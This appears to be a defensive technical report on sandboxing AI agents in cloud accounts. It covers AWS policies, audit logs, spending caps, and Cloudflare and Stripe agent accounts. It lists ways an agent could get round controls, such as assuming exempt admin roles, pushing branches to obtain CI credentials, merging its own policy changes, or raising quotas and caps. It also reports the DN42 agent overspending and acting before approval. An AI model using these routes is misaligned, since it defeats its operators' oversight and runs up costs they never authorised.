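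The policy identifies the models by matching "opus" or "sonnet" after "anthropic.claude" in their names. It doesn't block expensive models from other companies, or ones that Anthropic releases under a new name. A list of permitted models would block both until somebody approved them. CDDO already does this for server types, and AI models probably need it more because companies release them so often.

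### Administrator roles as a way through

An agent that obtains one of the exempt roles is not bound by the deny-all policy and several others. This could happen most easily if an NDX administrator runs a coding agent on a laptop while signed in. The agent would then use the administrator's role and could change any account in the pool, including locked ones. Administrators should start agents from a separate login that has no exempt role.

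An ordinary borrower would find it harder. The exemptions depend on role names, so an agent with full rights in its account might try to create a role called `InnovationSandbox-ndx-test`. The protected-controls policy prevents this by denying every action on roles with that prefix, so a borrower can't create, edit or assume one. The same applies to the `stacksets-exec-` roles.

The Control Tower role's protection is less certain. AWS's current template protects any role with "AWSControlTower" in its name, including `AWSControlTowerExecution`. CDDO's *Compliance* (2026) mentions only roles that start with `aws-controltower-` in its summary of NDX's policy, which would leave out `AWSControlTowerExecution`. If the summary is exact, a borrower with permission to edit roles could change who may use `AWSControlTowerExecution` and then run a server under it, free of most limits. CDDO may have shortened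 the description, so the live policy is worth checking.

An agent could also bypass the policies without entering a borrowed account. CDDO's *Cross-Account Trust Relationships* (2026) describes five roles in the hub account for GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically. The trust pattern for these roles accepts any branch of a named repository. A coding agent with write access to the repository could push a branch with a new script, which could probably obtain the role's credentials before anyone reviewed it. CDDO could close this gap by accepting only the main branch.

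The SCPs are also in a repository, and GitHub Actions applies each merged change to the organisation. CDDO recommends requiring a reviewer's approval first, which is essential if agents work on the code. An agent that can merge its own changes could remove the limits on all 240 accounts with one edit, perhaps while trying to fix a scenario that an SCP had blocked.

### Length limits and competing tools

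When CDDO wrote its cost rules, AWS limited each SCP to 5,120 characters, so CDDO had to split the rules into two policies. In May 2026 AWS (2026) doubled the limit to 10,240 characters and raised the number of SCPs allowed on one account, OU or root from 5 to 10. Each account, OU or root can now have up to 102,400 characters of SCP text, four times as much as before. CDDO could now merge its cost rules into one policy, and it has room for longer lists of permitted models or denied operations.

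One of NDX's tools could also undo changes made by another. CDDO manages its cost and restriction policies with Terraform, while Landing Zone Accelerator has a setting that reverses outside changes to SCPs. According to CDDO's *LZA Configuration* (2026), that setting was on in March 2026, although the project's proposal had recommended switching it off. The Terraform policies were still in place when CDDO listed them, but a later reversal might go unnoticed until an agent started a server larger than the policies allowed. A daily test that tries to start a forbidden server would catch the problem sooner.

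### Which idle accounts are locked

CDDO's documents conflict on where the deny-all policy applies. Its list of SCPs, its compliance summary and *AWS Architecture* (2026) name only the Available and Quarantine states. *Lease Lifecycle* and *ISB Core Architecture*, which CDDO based on the source code, add three more.

| State | CDDO's list of SCPs | Source code, and AWS's template |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Locked | Locked |
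| Quarantine | Locked | Locked |
| CleanUp | Not locked | Locked |
| Entry | Not listed | Locked |
| Exit | Not listed | Locked |
| Active | Not locked | Not locked |
| Frozen | Not locked | Not locked |

AWS's template supports the longer list because it attaches the policy to all five states. However, the template is from version 1.2.11, and NDX runs a modified copy of an older version. The template also shows only what the installer was meant to attach. CDDO drew its shorter list partly from AWS's live records, so both lists could be correct if a person or tool detached the policy after installation. The shorter list could also be a mistake. *AWS Architecture* contains at least one, since it says the organisation has 117 accounts but cites a data file that contains 247.

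The answer matters most for CleanUp. If accounts there aren't locked, an agent on a server inside the account could keep creating resources while AWS Nuke deletes them, until the tool deleted the server. Two successful runs in a row would then be weaker evidence that the account was empty. An administrator can check in a minute by using AWS's `ListTargetsForPolicy` operation, which lists the policy's current targets. The Ministry of Justice, in its guide, also tells staff to check live attachments when they investigate what an account can do.

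### The central audit log

NDX keeps its audit log outside the borrowed accounts. Control Tower creates a single CloudTrail log that, as AWS explains, covers the organisation's management account and every member account. The files go to an account called LogArchive, in an organisational unit for security accounts. Borrowers have no access to LogArchive, so if an agent deleted everything in its own account, the record of the deletions would survive.

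The agent can't switch the log off either. Users in a member account can see the organisation's log but can't delete it, stop it or change which events it records, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. The protected-controls policy also denies any action on Control Tower's logs and alert rules. In AWS's template this rule has fewer exemptions than the deny-all policy, so even the lending software's roles can't change the logging. Only Control Tower's role can stop AWS Config from recording changes to resources.

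CDDO also blocks borrowers from searching CloudTrail's event history. This makes it harder for an intruder to study the account, but it also stops engineers from looking up what happened when an agent does something odd. An organisation that lends accounts to agents could give engineers read-only access to their own account's entries in the central copy of the logs.

The log includes requests that AWS refused as well as those that succeeded. AWS's *Security OU* describes such logs as covering actions "taken (or attempted)". Refusals are some of the most useful entries when the user is an agent. A person usually stops after one or two refusals, so 40 in a minute from one role suggest an agent looking for a way round a limit. AWS recommends automatic alerts on selected log entries in sandbox accounts, and a burst of refusals would make a good trigger.

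NDX keeps Control Tower's logs for 365 days and its other central logs for 1,000 days, moving the latter to cheaper storage after the first year. CDDO rates NDX's audit arrangements as only partly meeting the UK government's cloud security principles, because archiving is limited. A year of logs should be enough for most agent experiments, which last a day.

### What the log leaves out

CloudTrail divides requests into management events, which create, change or delete resources, and data events, which read or change what is inside them. An organisation's log records management events by default, but customers have to switch on data events, including those for S3. CloudTrail doesn't record actions taken outside AWS's interface.

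| Agent's action | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a storage bucket | Yes |
| Deletes the files in a bucket | No, data event |
| Deletes a table in DynamoDB, AWS's key-value database | Yes |
| Deletes every item in the table | No, data event |
| Deletes a managed SQL database | Yes |
| Erases the tables inside it with an SQL command | No, never reaches AWS's interface |
| Starts a server | Yes |
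| Runs a command on the server | No, unless it goes through AWS's interface |

An agent could therefore destroy every file in a bucket without leaving a log entry, though deleting the empty bucket afterwards would leave one. NDX has an automatic check on whether accounts record data events for S3. But *LZA Configuration* lists that check only for the security, infrastructure and workload accounts, and it reports a missing setting without switching it on. Borrowed accounts probably don't record these events.

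AWS charges for data events, and an agent that reads a million files would produce a million events. A company could save money by recording only writes and deletions. It should also store the agent's transcript outside the account, since that may be the only record of the SQL commands the agent ran and its reasons for running them.

### Threat detection in a one-day account

NDX uses GuardDuty to scan logs for signs of an intruder and Macie to scan stored files for sensitive data. Security Hub collects the findings. A separate Audit account administers all three tools, so a borrower can't close a finding in that account.

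CDDO's documents are hard to reconcile on which accounts the tools cover. *Compliance* says they cover every account in the organisation and lists Landing Zone Accelerator's SCPs among the rules on borrowed accounts. But *LZA Configuration* says Landing Zone Accelerator neither manages nor monitors the pool, and that its main SCPs apply only to other OUs. One of those SCPs prevents tampering with GuardDuty, but none of the six policies that limit borrowers does. If *LZA Configuration* is right, borrowed accounts rely on GuardDuty's own restrictions on member accounts to prevent tampering. An administrator can check coverage by looking for the pool's accounts in the Audit account's member list.

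Even with full coverage, the loans are very short for this kind of monitoring. A loan lasts 24 hours, while one of NDX's rules allows a day to deal with a serious GuardDuty finding and a week for a medium one. The wipe may therefore destroy the server that caused the alarm before anyone looks at it. The central log would still show how the agent created the server, but not what ran on it. An administrator could preserve the account's contents by moving it to Quarantine by hand as soon as a serious finding appears. NDX also has no central system for searching all its security logs together, so somebody would have to gather the evidence from several places.

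GuardDuty isn't designed to catch an agent's honest mistakes, since those requests come from the agent's usual role and address.

### A separate role for each agent

An audit log helps only if the organisation can tell who made each request. According to AWS, individual sandbox accounts make it easier to identify who owns a resource, while accounts shared by a small team are simpler to monitor and manage. NDX lends each account to one person. Its lease records contain the borrower's email address, the account number and the lease dates, so staff can trace any request in the account to one borrower.

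The logs don't show whether the borrower or an agent made a request. Suppose a council officer runs two agents under the same login, one to build a website and the other to remove unused resources, and the website's database disappears. CloudTrail shows the officer's name and the same role for every request. The type of program that sent the request may help identify the agent, but both agents could be using the same command-line tool.

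If each agent had its own role, the log would show which one deleted the database. The organisation could also give the roles different permissions, so that the agent building the website couldn't delete databases at all. Agents that share a role all get the permissions that the most demanding one needs.

Innovation Sandbox doesn't create such roles. It gives each borrower a single level of access, as a user, manager or administrator. Borrowers can't switch roles inside the account because AWS's list of services leaves out STS. Running each agent on its own server is a practical way round this, because the server gets its role directly from AWS. CloudTrail labels each request with the server's identifier, so the agents can be told apart even if someone gives two servers the same role by mistake.

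Requests from a server don't carry the borrower's name, so staff need the lease record to trace them to a person. The software deletes old lease records after a period that administrators choose. If that period is shorter than the time the audit log is kept, some log entries will show what an agent did, but staff won't be able to find out who was running it.

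## The DN42 bill and spending limits

In May 2026 an AI agent with full access to its operator's AWS account ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. It was trying to scan DN42, a private network where hobbyists practise the routing methods that internet providers use. The agent bought far more computing power than the job needed, and the operator noticed only when the charges appeared on a credit card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

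### What the agent bought

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent first contacted DN42's volunteers on 9 May, asking them to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It explained that its instructions didn't let it write code in repositories and that its AWS key would expire the following week. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

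The owner agreed, and later that day the agent applied properly. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), the agent proposed to scan a block of 2^120 addresses every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. No amount of hardware could have done this. One DN42 member estimated that scanning a single subnet of 2^64 addresses would take on the order of a thousand years, and the block contains about 72 quadrillion such subnets.

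According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five of AWS's m8g.12xlarge servers for this job, each with 48 virtual processors. It added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. It described all of these in a template for CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, and applied the template repeatedly, creating another copy of everything each time. DN42's members thought a rented server costing $5 a month could have handled a sensible scan.

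The agent started the servers before anyone had approved its application. It then urged the volunteers to hurry because the servers were "consuming credits with each passing hour", although it could have switched them off. Once the volunteers had decided that the agent meant harm, they tried to waste its time and its operator's money, for example by asking it to calculate how long its scan would take. After about 24 hours the operator stopped the agent, then emailed the network's mailing list to ask for donations towards the bill.

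The figure for the bill comes from the operator, who was asking strangers for money. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, points out that outsiders can't check the underlying messages. It's also unclear whether the operator had set up any alerts.

A rough check against AWS prices suggests that the operator's explanation, that the agent had duplicated its template many times, is plausible. AWS's *EC2 Linux Pricing*, which covers its China region, lists this family of servers at 0.269 yuan per virtual processor per hour. At an assumed seven yuan to the dollar, that is 3.8 cents per processor, or $1.85 an hour for one of the agent's servers. Five of them would cost about $221 a day, a thirtieth of the bill, and regional price differences are too small to explain that gap. One DN42 member spoke of 30 servers, which would have cost about $1,330 a day. Load balancers,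 Lambda functions and outgoing data could account for the rest of the bill.

### Spending rate times delay

A bill of $6,531.30 over 24 hours averages $272 an hour. At that rate the operator would have passed a $100 threshold in 22 minutes. The loss then depends on how long it takes somebody to find out:

loss before detection = spending rate × delay

The table applies this to the DN42 agent and to a $2-an-hour server that somebody forgot to switch off.

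| Delay | Forgotten server | DN42 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.17 | $23 |
| 1 hour | $2 | $272 |
| 8 hours | $16 | $2,177 |
| 12 hours | $24 | $3,266 |
| 24 hours | $48 | $6,531 |

A day's delay is acceptable only for the forgotten server. The expiry date on the agent's key would have helped little, since a week of charges at $272 an hour comes to about $45,700.

If an alert has a threshold, the delay includes the time taken to reach it, and the formula becomes:

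loss before detection = threshold + spending rate × lag

The lag here is the time between spending crossing the threshold and someone being alerted. With a $100 threshold and a 24-hour lag, the operator would have lost $6,631 before the alert arrived, slightly more than the actual bill. Lowering the threshold to $10 would have saved only $90. Halving the lag would have saved $3,266.

The actual hourly rate wasn't constant, because the agent kept adding copies. If the rate had risen steadily from zero, the operator would have passed $100 after about three hours and been spending $544 an hour by the end of the day. Each hour of delay would then have cost more than the one before.

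### Why budget alerts come late

AWS Budgets tracks spending using billing data, which lags behind usage because AWS first has to turn usage into charges. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before it notifies the customer. InfoQ reports that billing data can lag by up to 24 hours.

Other details make these alerts a poor fit for agents. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If one agent overspends on the 3rd and another on the 20th, a monthly budget triggers no second email for the same threshold. Alerts based on forecasts could come earlier, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, and a new sandbox account has none. A daily budget doesn't help much either, because AWS compares it with the previous day's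 spending.

Somebody then has to read the alert email. In *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, Heaton (2026) imagines one that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. If the reader starts work at nine, that adds 33 hours of delay, or about $9,000 of spending at the DN42 agent's rate.

Other controls act sooner. Some act before any money is spent:

| Control | When it acts | What it misses |
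|---|---|---|
| SCP that denies large servers | Before the server starts | Many small servers |
| Service quota | Before the server starts | Costs that the quota doesn't count |
| Alert on creation calls | Within minutes | Costs that grow without new resources |
| Budget alert | Hours to a day later | Everything spent in the meantime |
| Budget action that removes access | Hours to a day later | Resources that are already running |

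### Limits on type and number

An SCP that denied large servers would have blocked the DN42 agent's first launch. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends this kind of policy because an agent that can start only small servers can do less damage.

Like the NDX:Try policies, though, the SCP would not limit the number of servers. Prices in this server family are proportional to size, so 60 servers with 4 processors each would cost exactly as much as 5 with 48. An agent that got an error when requesting the large servers might well have started 60 small ones, especially if it still believed it needed the capacity.

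A service quota sets the missing limit. AWS's main quota for ordinary servers counts the virtual processors in each region, so the worst case for servers is:

highest hourly cost = processor quota × number of regions × highest price per processor-hour

The SCP determines the last two terms by restricting regions and server types. Suppose a sandbox account has a quota of 256 processors per region and permits only the m8g family, at 3.8 cents per processor-hour.

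| Regions allowed | Processors | Cost per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | $9.84 | $236 |
| 2 | 512 | $19.68 | $472 |
| 12 | 3,072 | $118 | $2,834 |

A company can also set its quota based on the most it is willing to lose in a day. To keep the worst day under $100 with two regions, it would need a quota of about 54 processors in each. The quota works even if nobody notices the problem and the billing data is out of date, so it is a much firmer limit than a $100 alert.

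An agent with broad permissions could try to raise the quota by calling AWS's `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` operation, and it would have a reason to do so if a launch failed for lack of quota. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose job is to monitor quotas, and even that design requires human approval for this call and sets a fixed maximum. In a sandbox, it would be simpler to deny the operation with an SCP.

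The formula covers only servers. Disks, databases, load balancers and model calls need their own calculations, and outgoing data can cost far more than the server that sends it. Each of the DN42 agent's servers could send 22.5 gigabits per second. At half that speed, one server sends about 5,000 gigabytes an hour. Even at an assumed price of one cent a gigabyte, that costs $50 an hour, about 27 times the server's hourly price. A processor quota would not prevent this, so a company that lends accounts to agents should also restrict what the agents' servers can send out.

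### Alerts on the call itself

A request to start a server appears in CloudTrail within minutes, but its cost may take a day to appear in the billing data. InfoQ therefore recommends setting up alerts on three operations before giving an agent its first credential: `RunInstances`, which starts servers; `CreateStack`, which builds everything in a CloudFormation template; and `InvokeModel`, which sends a request to an AI model on Bedrock.

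Operators would soon ignore an alert on every one of these calls, because experiments are supposed to create resources. An alert based on a count works better, since one new stack is normal but a fifth copy of the same stack within an hour suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. In the DN42 case, such an alert could have reached the operator while the bill was still small.

A program could also use these records to keep a running estimate of spending, without waiting for AWS's billing system. It would look up each server's hourly price when the server starts and multiply it by the hours since then. The estimate would leave out data transfer and other charges that depend on use, but it would have shown the duplicated servers.

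In a sandbox, the alert can trigger a program that blocks the agent from launching anything new and stops its servers, without waiting for somebody to read the alert. A false alarm interrupts an experiment, which is usually acceptable. The program should run in another account, because an agent with administrator rights could delete it while cleaning up.

### Removing access automatically

According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, AWS Budgets can do more than send emails when spending passes a threshold. It can attach an SCP or another permission policy, or target particular servers and databases. These actions can run automatically or wait for someone's approval. Waiting for approval makes little sense with an agent, since it adds a person's delay to the delay in the billing data.

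Even an automatic budget action comes late, and blocking new resources doesn't stop the existing ones. In the version of the DN42 case where spending rose steadily all day, the agent would have spent $1,633 by hour 12 and would be spending $272 an hour. If a budget action then blocked all new launches but left everything running, the next 12 hours would cost another $3,266. The total bill would be $4,899, only a quarter less than without the action.

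Stopping the servers is better, but an Auto Scaling group, which keeps a set number of servers running, will replace any of its servers that the budget stops. AWS therefore advises adding a second action that removes permissions from the role the group uses. Also, a budget in the management account can attach an SCP to a sandbox account but can't stop servers there, so the action that stops them has to be set up inside the sandbox, where the agent may be able to change it.

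Some of these actions are also temporary. When AWS (2020) introduced them, it explained that permission policies and SCPs reset at the start of each budget period, while stopped servers stay stopped. An agent that loses its permissions on 30 June could get them back on 1 July and, if it is still running, resume its loop. A company should therefore end the agent's session as well as revoke its permissions.

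AWS also publishes an open-source tool, Budget Controls for AWS. It sends an email when spending reaches 80% of the budget, and at 90% it starts whatever actions the account's owner has chosen. The remaining 10% is meant to absorb the delay. On a $1,000 budget, that is $100, which would last 22 minutes at the DN42 agent's rate of spending.

### A $14,000 bill from stolen keys

InfoQ also reports a larger bill caused by theft. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had stolen permanent access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. Schmidt, who described the incident, blamed two defaults. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the switch that customers had used to enable each model. The agency's chatbot needed only Haiku, a cheap model, and the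 agency had expected a bill under $100.

Spread over a full day, $14,000 is $583 an hour, about twice the DN42 rate. The attackers didn't have to start any servers. Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect quoted by InfoQ, notes that thieves with ordinary cloud keys still need infrastructure they can make money from, whereas thieves with a key to AI models can run up thousands of dollars of usage almost at once.

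Several limits that would have contained the DN42 agent would therefore have done nothing for the agency, and the reverse is also true.

| Limit | DN42 agent | Stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| Deny large servers | Blocks the first launch | No effect |
| Processor quota | Limits the number of servers | No effect |
| Credentials that expire within hours | Little effect, since the agent can renew them | Cuts off the thief, unless they can still reach the server |
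| Deny costly models | No effect on the servers | Leaves only cheap models |
| Alert on creation calls | Catches the repeated stacks | Needs an alert on model calls instead |

An alert on model calls is harder to design than one on servers, because the agency's own chatbot makes the same calls all day. The alert could trigger on calls to a model the chatbot never uses, or on an unusual number of requests. According to a practitioner in the same discussion, AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for unusual spending, works better when it monitors only Bedrock. It still depends on billing data.

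Mistakes can also produce this kind of bill. PulseAugur's *AWS Bedrock user hit with $30K bill from Claude AI agent loop*, a summary of a report in The Register, describes an agent that entered a recursive loop while writing software. No one had stolen a key, so shorter-lived credentials probably wouldn't have helped. A sandbox in which agents can call models needs a limit on those calls even if its credentials are safe.

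### Hard spending caps in late 2026

For years the usual advice was to combine alerts with homemade shutdown scripts, because the big providers didn't offer a general way to stop spending at a set amount. That began to change in 2026, when Google Cloud launched spend caps in July and AWS announced spend limits on 16 September (Willison, 2026, *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*).

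AWS's version is the broader of the two. The customer sets the most they will pay per month for a project, and if usage reaches that amount, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. Heaton adds that AWS sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90%. According to AWS, customers can also choose early controls, which block new launches or pause resources as spending approaches the limit. The feature is meant for experiments and learning, as a sandbox is, but AWS has so far released it to only a limited number of customers.

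Google's spending caps became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). When a service in a project reaches its monthly budget, Google pauses new usage of that service but deletes nothing. InfoQ lists four services: the Gemini API, the Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Aleinikov (2026), in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, counts six and warns that the caps don't stop charges for Google's Kubernetes service, network gateways or committed purchases. The caps could therefore stop a loop of model calls like the one behind the $30,000 bill. But Google's ordinary rented servers aren't on InfoQ's list, so an agent that started servers as the DN42 agent did could apparently keep adding charges.

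| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A whole project | Particular services in a project |
| At the limit | Pauses the project and stops its resources | Pauses new usage of the service |
| Who can use it | A limited number of customers | All customers |
| Spending past the limit | AWS says costs stay within it | Google bills any overrun before the pause takes effect |

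As with a late alert, the overrun on Google's cap equals the agent's hourly spending multiplied by the delay in hours. If a pause took effect after an hour, an agent spending $272 an hour would exceed its cap by $272. That is far better than a day's delay, but the company should set the cap a little below what it can afford to lose.

Azure has long had a spending limit for subscriptions that come with free credit, such as trials, but has not traditionally offered it on pay-as-you-go subscriptions. Anyone who gives an agent an Azure subscription should check whether that type has a limit.

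On 1 December, AWS also announced spending limits for Bedrock (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). The limits are aimed at the kind of bill the agency received. Faisal also describes Greenlight, a service in preview that holds agents to rules their company has written.

An agent with the project owner's login could get around a spend limit. The owner of an AWS project can remove the limit at any time, after which AWS stops monitoring the project's costs, and raising the limit reactivates a paused project. An agent might do either to finish its task, just as it might request a higher quota. The person who sets the limit should keep the owner's login away from the agent.

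### What a hard cap would break

A working cap will sometimes stop things that people wanted to keep running. Willison argues that most businesses would still prefer their applications to return errors than to get a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He wants caps to be the default, with a clearly labelled checkbox for customers who would rather take the risk.

He is surely right about hobby projects, but for a business the answer depends on what the application earns. Suppose an online shop takes $2,000 a day and reaches its monthly cap on the evening of the 20th, and nobody raises the cap until the new month. The shop loses $20,000 in sales over ten days, more than the agency's bill. In practice somebody would notice much sooner, but even a few hours offline on a busy day could cost more than the overspending. An attacker could also take a capped site down by sending it enough traffic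 to use up the budget.

None of this applies to an agent's sandbox if production is in a separate project. If they share one, an agent that duplicates a template can use up the month's budget overnight and shut down the company's website. With separate projects, the same mistake pauses only the experiment. The agent may lose unsaved work from a running job, and anyone working with it may have to wait for somebody to raise the limit.

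That wait could be long, because both providers' caps are monthly. At the DN42 rate, an agent would use up a $500 monthly cap in less than two hours, leaving the project's other experiments with no budget for the rest of the month. Kelly argues that a spending limit should apply to a single run of an agent, because a limit on a shared account stops everyone who uses it. Kelly's company sells a gateway that checks each call an agent makes before letting it through, though an agent that keeps its own AWS credentials can bypass the gateway. Giving each run its own account or project achieves much the same with the providers' own tools, since the cap then applies only to that run.

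## Cloudflare's temporary accounts and Stripe's spending cap

Giving every run of an agent its own account is practical only if accounts are quick to create. Signing up with a cloud provider usually means filling in a web page, entering a confirmation code and copying a token, which an agent running in the background can't do by itself. In June 2026, Cloudflare, which protects websites and hosts small programs called Workers, introduced temporary accounts for agents. An agent can publish a Worker with one command before anyone has signed up, and Cloudflare deletes the temporary account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it.

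For agents that need accounts that last and money to spend, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe had launched a different arrangement in April, with a default spending cap of $100 a month for each provider.

### From deployment to deletion

Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, argue that agents work by trial and error, so they need cheap places to publish something, look at it and try again. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* gives the steps:

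1. The agent runs `wrangler deploy`. If nobody is logged in, Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, prints a message telling it to add `--temporary`, so the agent needn't have heard of the feature.
2. Wrangler solves a puzzle that costs some computing time, which is meant to discourage mass sign-ups.
3. Cloudflare creates an account and returns a token for working in it and a claim link. Wrangler then publishes the Worker at a public web address.
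4. The agent can check the page, change its code and redeploy as often as it likes. Wrangler reuses the same account while the token and link are valid.
5. A person opens the claim link, signs in or signs up, and completes the prompts. Opening the link before the deadline isn't enough.
6. If nobody completes the claim in time, Cloudflare deletes the account and its resources.

In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Willison (2026) describes trying the temporary accounts two days after their launch. He had a coding agent build a tool that follows web redirects, and the deployment worked as advertised. He adds that the accounts are just as useful to people.

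The account can hold very little:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Static files | 1,000, each up to 5 MiB |
| D1, Cloudflare's SQL database | One database of 100 MB |
| Queues | 10 |
| Hyperdrive, which connects Workers to databases elsewhere | 2 databases, 10 connections |

Nobody has given Cloudflare a payment method, so the agent can't run up a bill there.

The weak point is Hyperdrive. An agent that has the password to a production database can use Hyperdrive to connect a Worker in its throwaway account to that database and change the data. Deleting the account an hour later doesn't undo the changes. The Worker's address is also public, so anything private that the agent publishes may have been copied before the deletion.

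The `--temporary` option works only when Wrangler finds no other Cloudflare credentials, and otherwise gives an error. If an engineer is logged in to Cloudflare on their laptop, an agent running there will therefore deploy to the engineer's real account by default. A company that wants its agents to use temporary accounts has to run the agents somewhere without that login, such as in a container.

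Wrangler also stores the temporary token in the computer user's settings folder, so two agents running under the same user would probably share one account, and either could overwrite the other's work. Running each agent under a separate user or in its own container avoids this too.

### How an agent gets an account and a way to pay

Stripe Projects lets an agent sign up for services from more than 60 providers, including hosts, databases and AI models. A person first installs Stripe's command-line tool and logs in. The agent then looks through a catalogue of services and chooses one.

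Stripe confirms the user's identity to the provider. According to Cloudflare (2026), if the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns a token. If it already has one, the user must grant access through an ordinary sign-in page. The agent can then rent services, register a domain and publish a finished application.

For payment, Stripe sends the provider a shared payment token, which refers to the user's card without containing the card number. The agent never sees the card details either. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that each token has a maximum amount and an expiry date, works for one seller only and can be revoked. A leaked token would therefore expose much less than a leaked card number.

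The $100 default applies to each provider separately. With three providers, the agent can spend $300 a month, as Stripe warns in its documentation. With 60, it could spend $6,000, nearly as much as the DN42 bill. To cap the total, the user has to set limits for each provider that add up to the budget.

Kernel's *Stripe Projects*, the provider's instructions for agents, gives the default spending cap as "often" $50. Because the default isn't certain, users should set the limit themselves before the agent starts.

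### Who can raise the cap

A user raises the cap by running `stripe projects billing update --limit` followed by the new amount. Stripe's documentation says agents use the same command-line tool as people, and it doesn't mention any extra approval for this command. An agent that can run the tool can apparently raise its own cap, just as it might request a higher service quota. Kernel's instructions tell agents to ask the developer to raise the cap, but they don't prevent agents from raising it themselves.

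Stripe is stricter with companies that build the same service into their own products. In *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, it tells them to get fresh approval from an authorised user before raising a limit, and never to let a coding agent call the API directly. Individual developers need the same protection. Until they have it, a card with a low limit set at the bank would be safer, because the agent can't change that limit from the command line.

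The remaining human checks are also weaker than they look. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that need a person: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge code. But Stripe's tool has an `--accept-tos` option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting the user, and an agent can add that option to a command itself.

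### What happens at the cap

When spending reaches the cap, the user can't add or upgrade paid services. The billing company Orb notes that Stripe immediately rejects a charge on a token that has run out.

Blocking a charge doesn't necessarily stop the service. Stripe calls the cap "an authorization limit, not a lifecycle policy" and warns platforms not to assume that reaching it deletes anything or keeps the service available. Each provider decides what to do about a customer whose payment fails.

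Suppose a database provider bills for usage at the end of the month, and an agent with a $100 cap has run up $400 in usage. Stripe would block any charge above $100, but the user might still owe the provider the other $300. Under Stripe's terms, the user is the provider's customer, and Stripe stays out of disputes between them. The cap protects users best when providers charge in advance or switch off the service after a failed payment.

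Users who raise the cap on Cloudflare have little other protection against overspending. Cloudflare suggests budget alerts, but according to its *Changelog* these only send an email the day after spending passes the threshold. In a comment on the temporary accounts quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026), Willison complained that Cloudflare still hadn't introduced hard billing caps.

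### Purchases that outlast the experiment

Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, describes an agent that keeps retrying an unreliable paid service overnight and spends $400 on a task that should have cost $5. The default cap would probably limit that loss to $100 if the provider charged for each retry as it happened.

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing cheaply. Hughes gives the example of an agent that misreads its instructions and buys the wrong domain. A commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed this mistake in Cloudflare's demonstration video, where the prompt specified superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc. Domains don't expire when the experiment ends, so someone should approve each one by name.

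Hughes recommends labelling every purchase so that the seller can recognise a repeated request and charge only once. Stripe's preview interface for platforms doesn't support this yet, so an agent that retried a request after it timed out could pay for two databases. Stripe tells the platform to check what happened after a timeout and ask the user before trying again.

Some of Stripe's later changes address these worries. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* (June 2026), Banna, who leads the product, announced custom caps for each provider, a single view of spending, and separate environments for development and production. Agents start in development, and Banna writes that an agent that goes "off-script" won't reach production.

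That promise is too strong. An agent can switch environments with `stripe projects env use production`. If the user has already downloaded the production credentials, an agent running as that user can read them, even though the file is restricted to that user. The agent could also permanently delete a service and its data by running `stripe projects remove` with an option that skips the confirmation. Production should be in a different Stripe account, under a login that the agent doesn't have.

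Under Stripe's (2026) terms for the service, users are responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases the users didn't authorise and ones caused by hallucinations. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe.

### Deleting an account or wiping it for reuse

Cloudflare's temporary accounts and Innovation Sandbox both assume that an experiment is disposable, but they suit experiments of very different sizes.

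| | Cloudflare temporary account | Innovation Sandbox lease |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 60 minutes | Set by a manager, often days |
| Size | A small website or program | Whatever quotas and policies allow |
| At the end | Cloudflare deletes the account | A tool deletes what it recognises, and someone else borrows the account |
| Possible leftovers | Effects outside the account | Those, plus unrecognised resources and altered roles |
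| Record for the employer | None unless the agent's own activity is logged | The organisation's audit log |

Deleting an account is cleaner than wiping it for reuse, because no later user can inherit what a wipe would have missed. Cloudflare can easily delete its temporary accounts because it permits so few kinds of resource in them.

The short lifetime rules out a lot of work. An agent can test a web form in an hour, but it can't train a model or find out whether a program slowly runs out of memory. Redeploying doesn't appear to extend the account's lifetime. An agent that finishes at two in the morning will usually lose its account before anyone wakes up. The code remains on the agent's machine and can be deployed again, but the contents of the database are lost unless the agent copied them.

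### Anonymous accounts and the employer's logs

Anyone can create a temporary account without giving a name, so a fraudster could use one to host a fake login page, and an hour is long enough to steal passwords. Cloudflare tries to prevent this with the puzzle, a limit on how fast anyone can create accounts, and further abuse checks that it doesn't describe.

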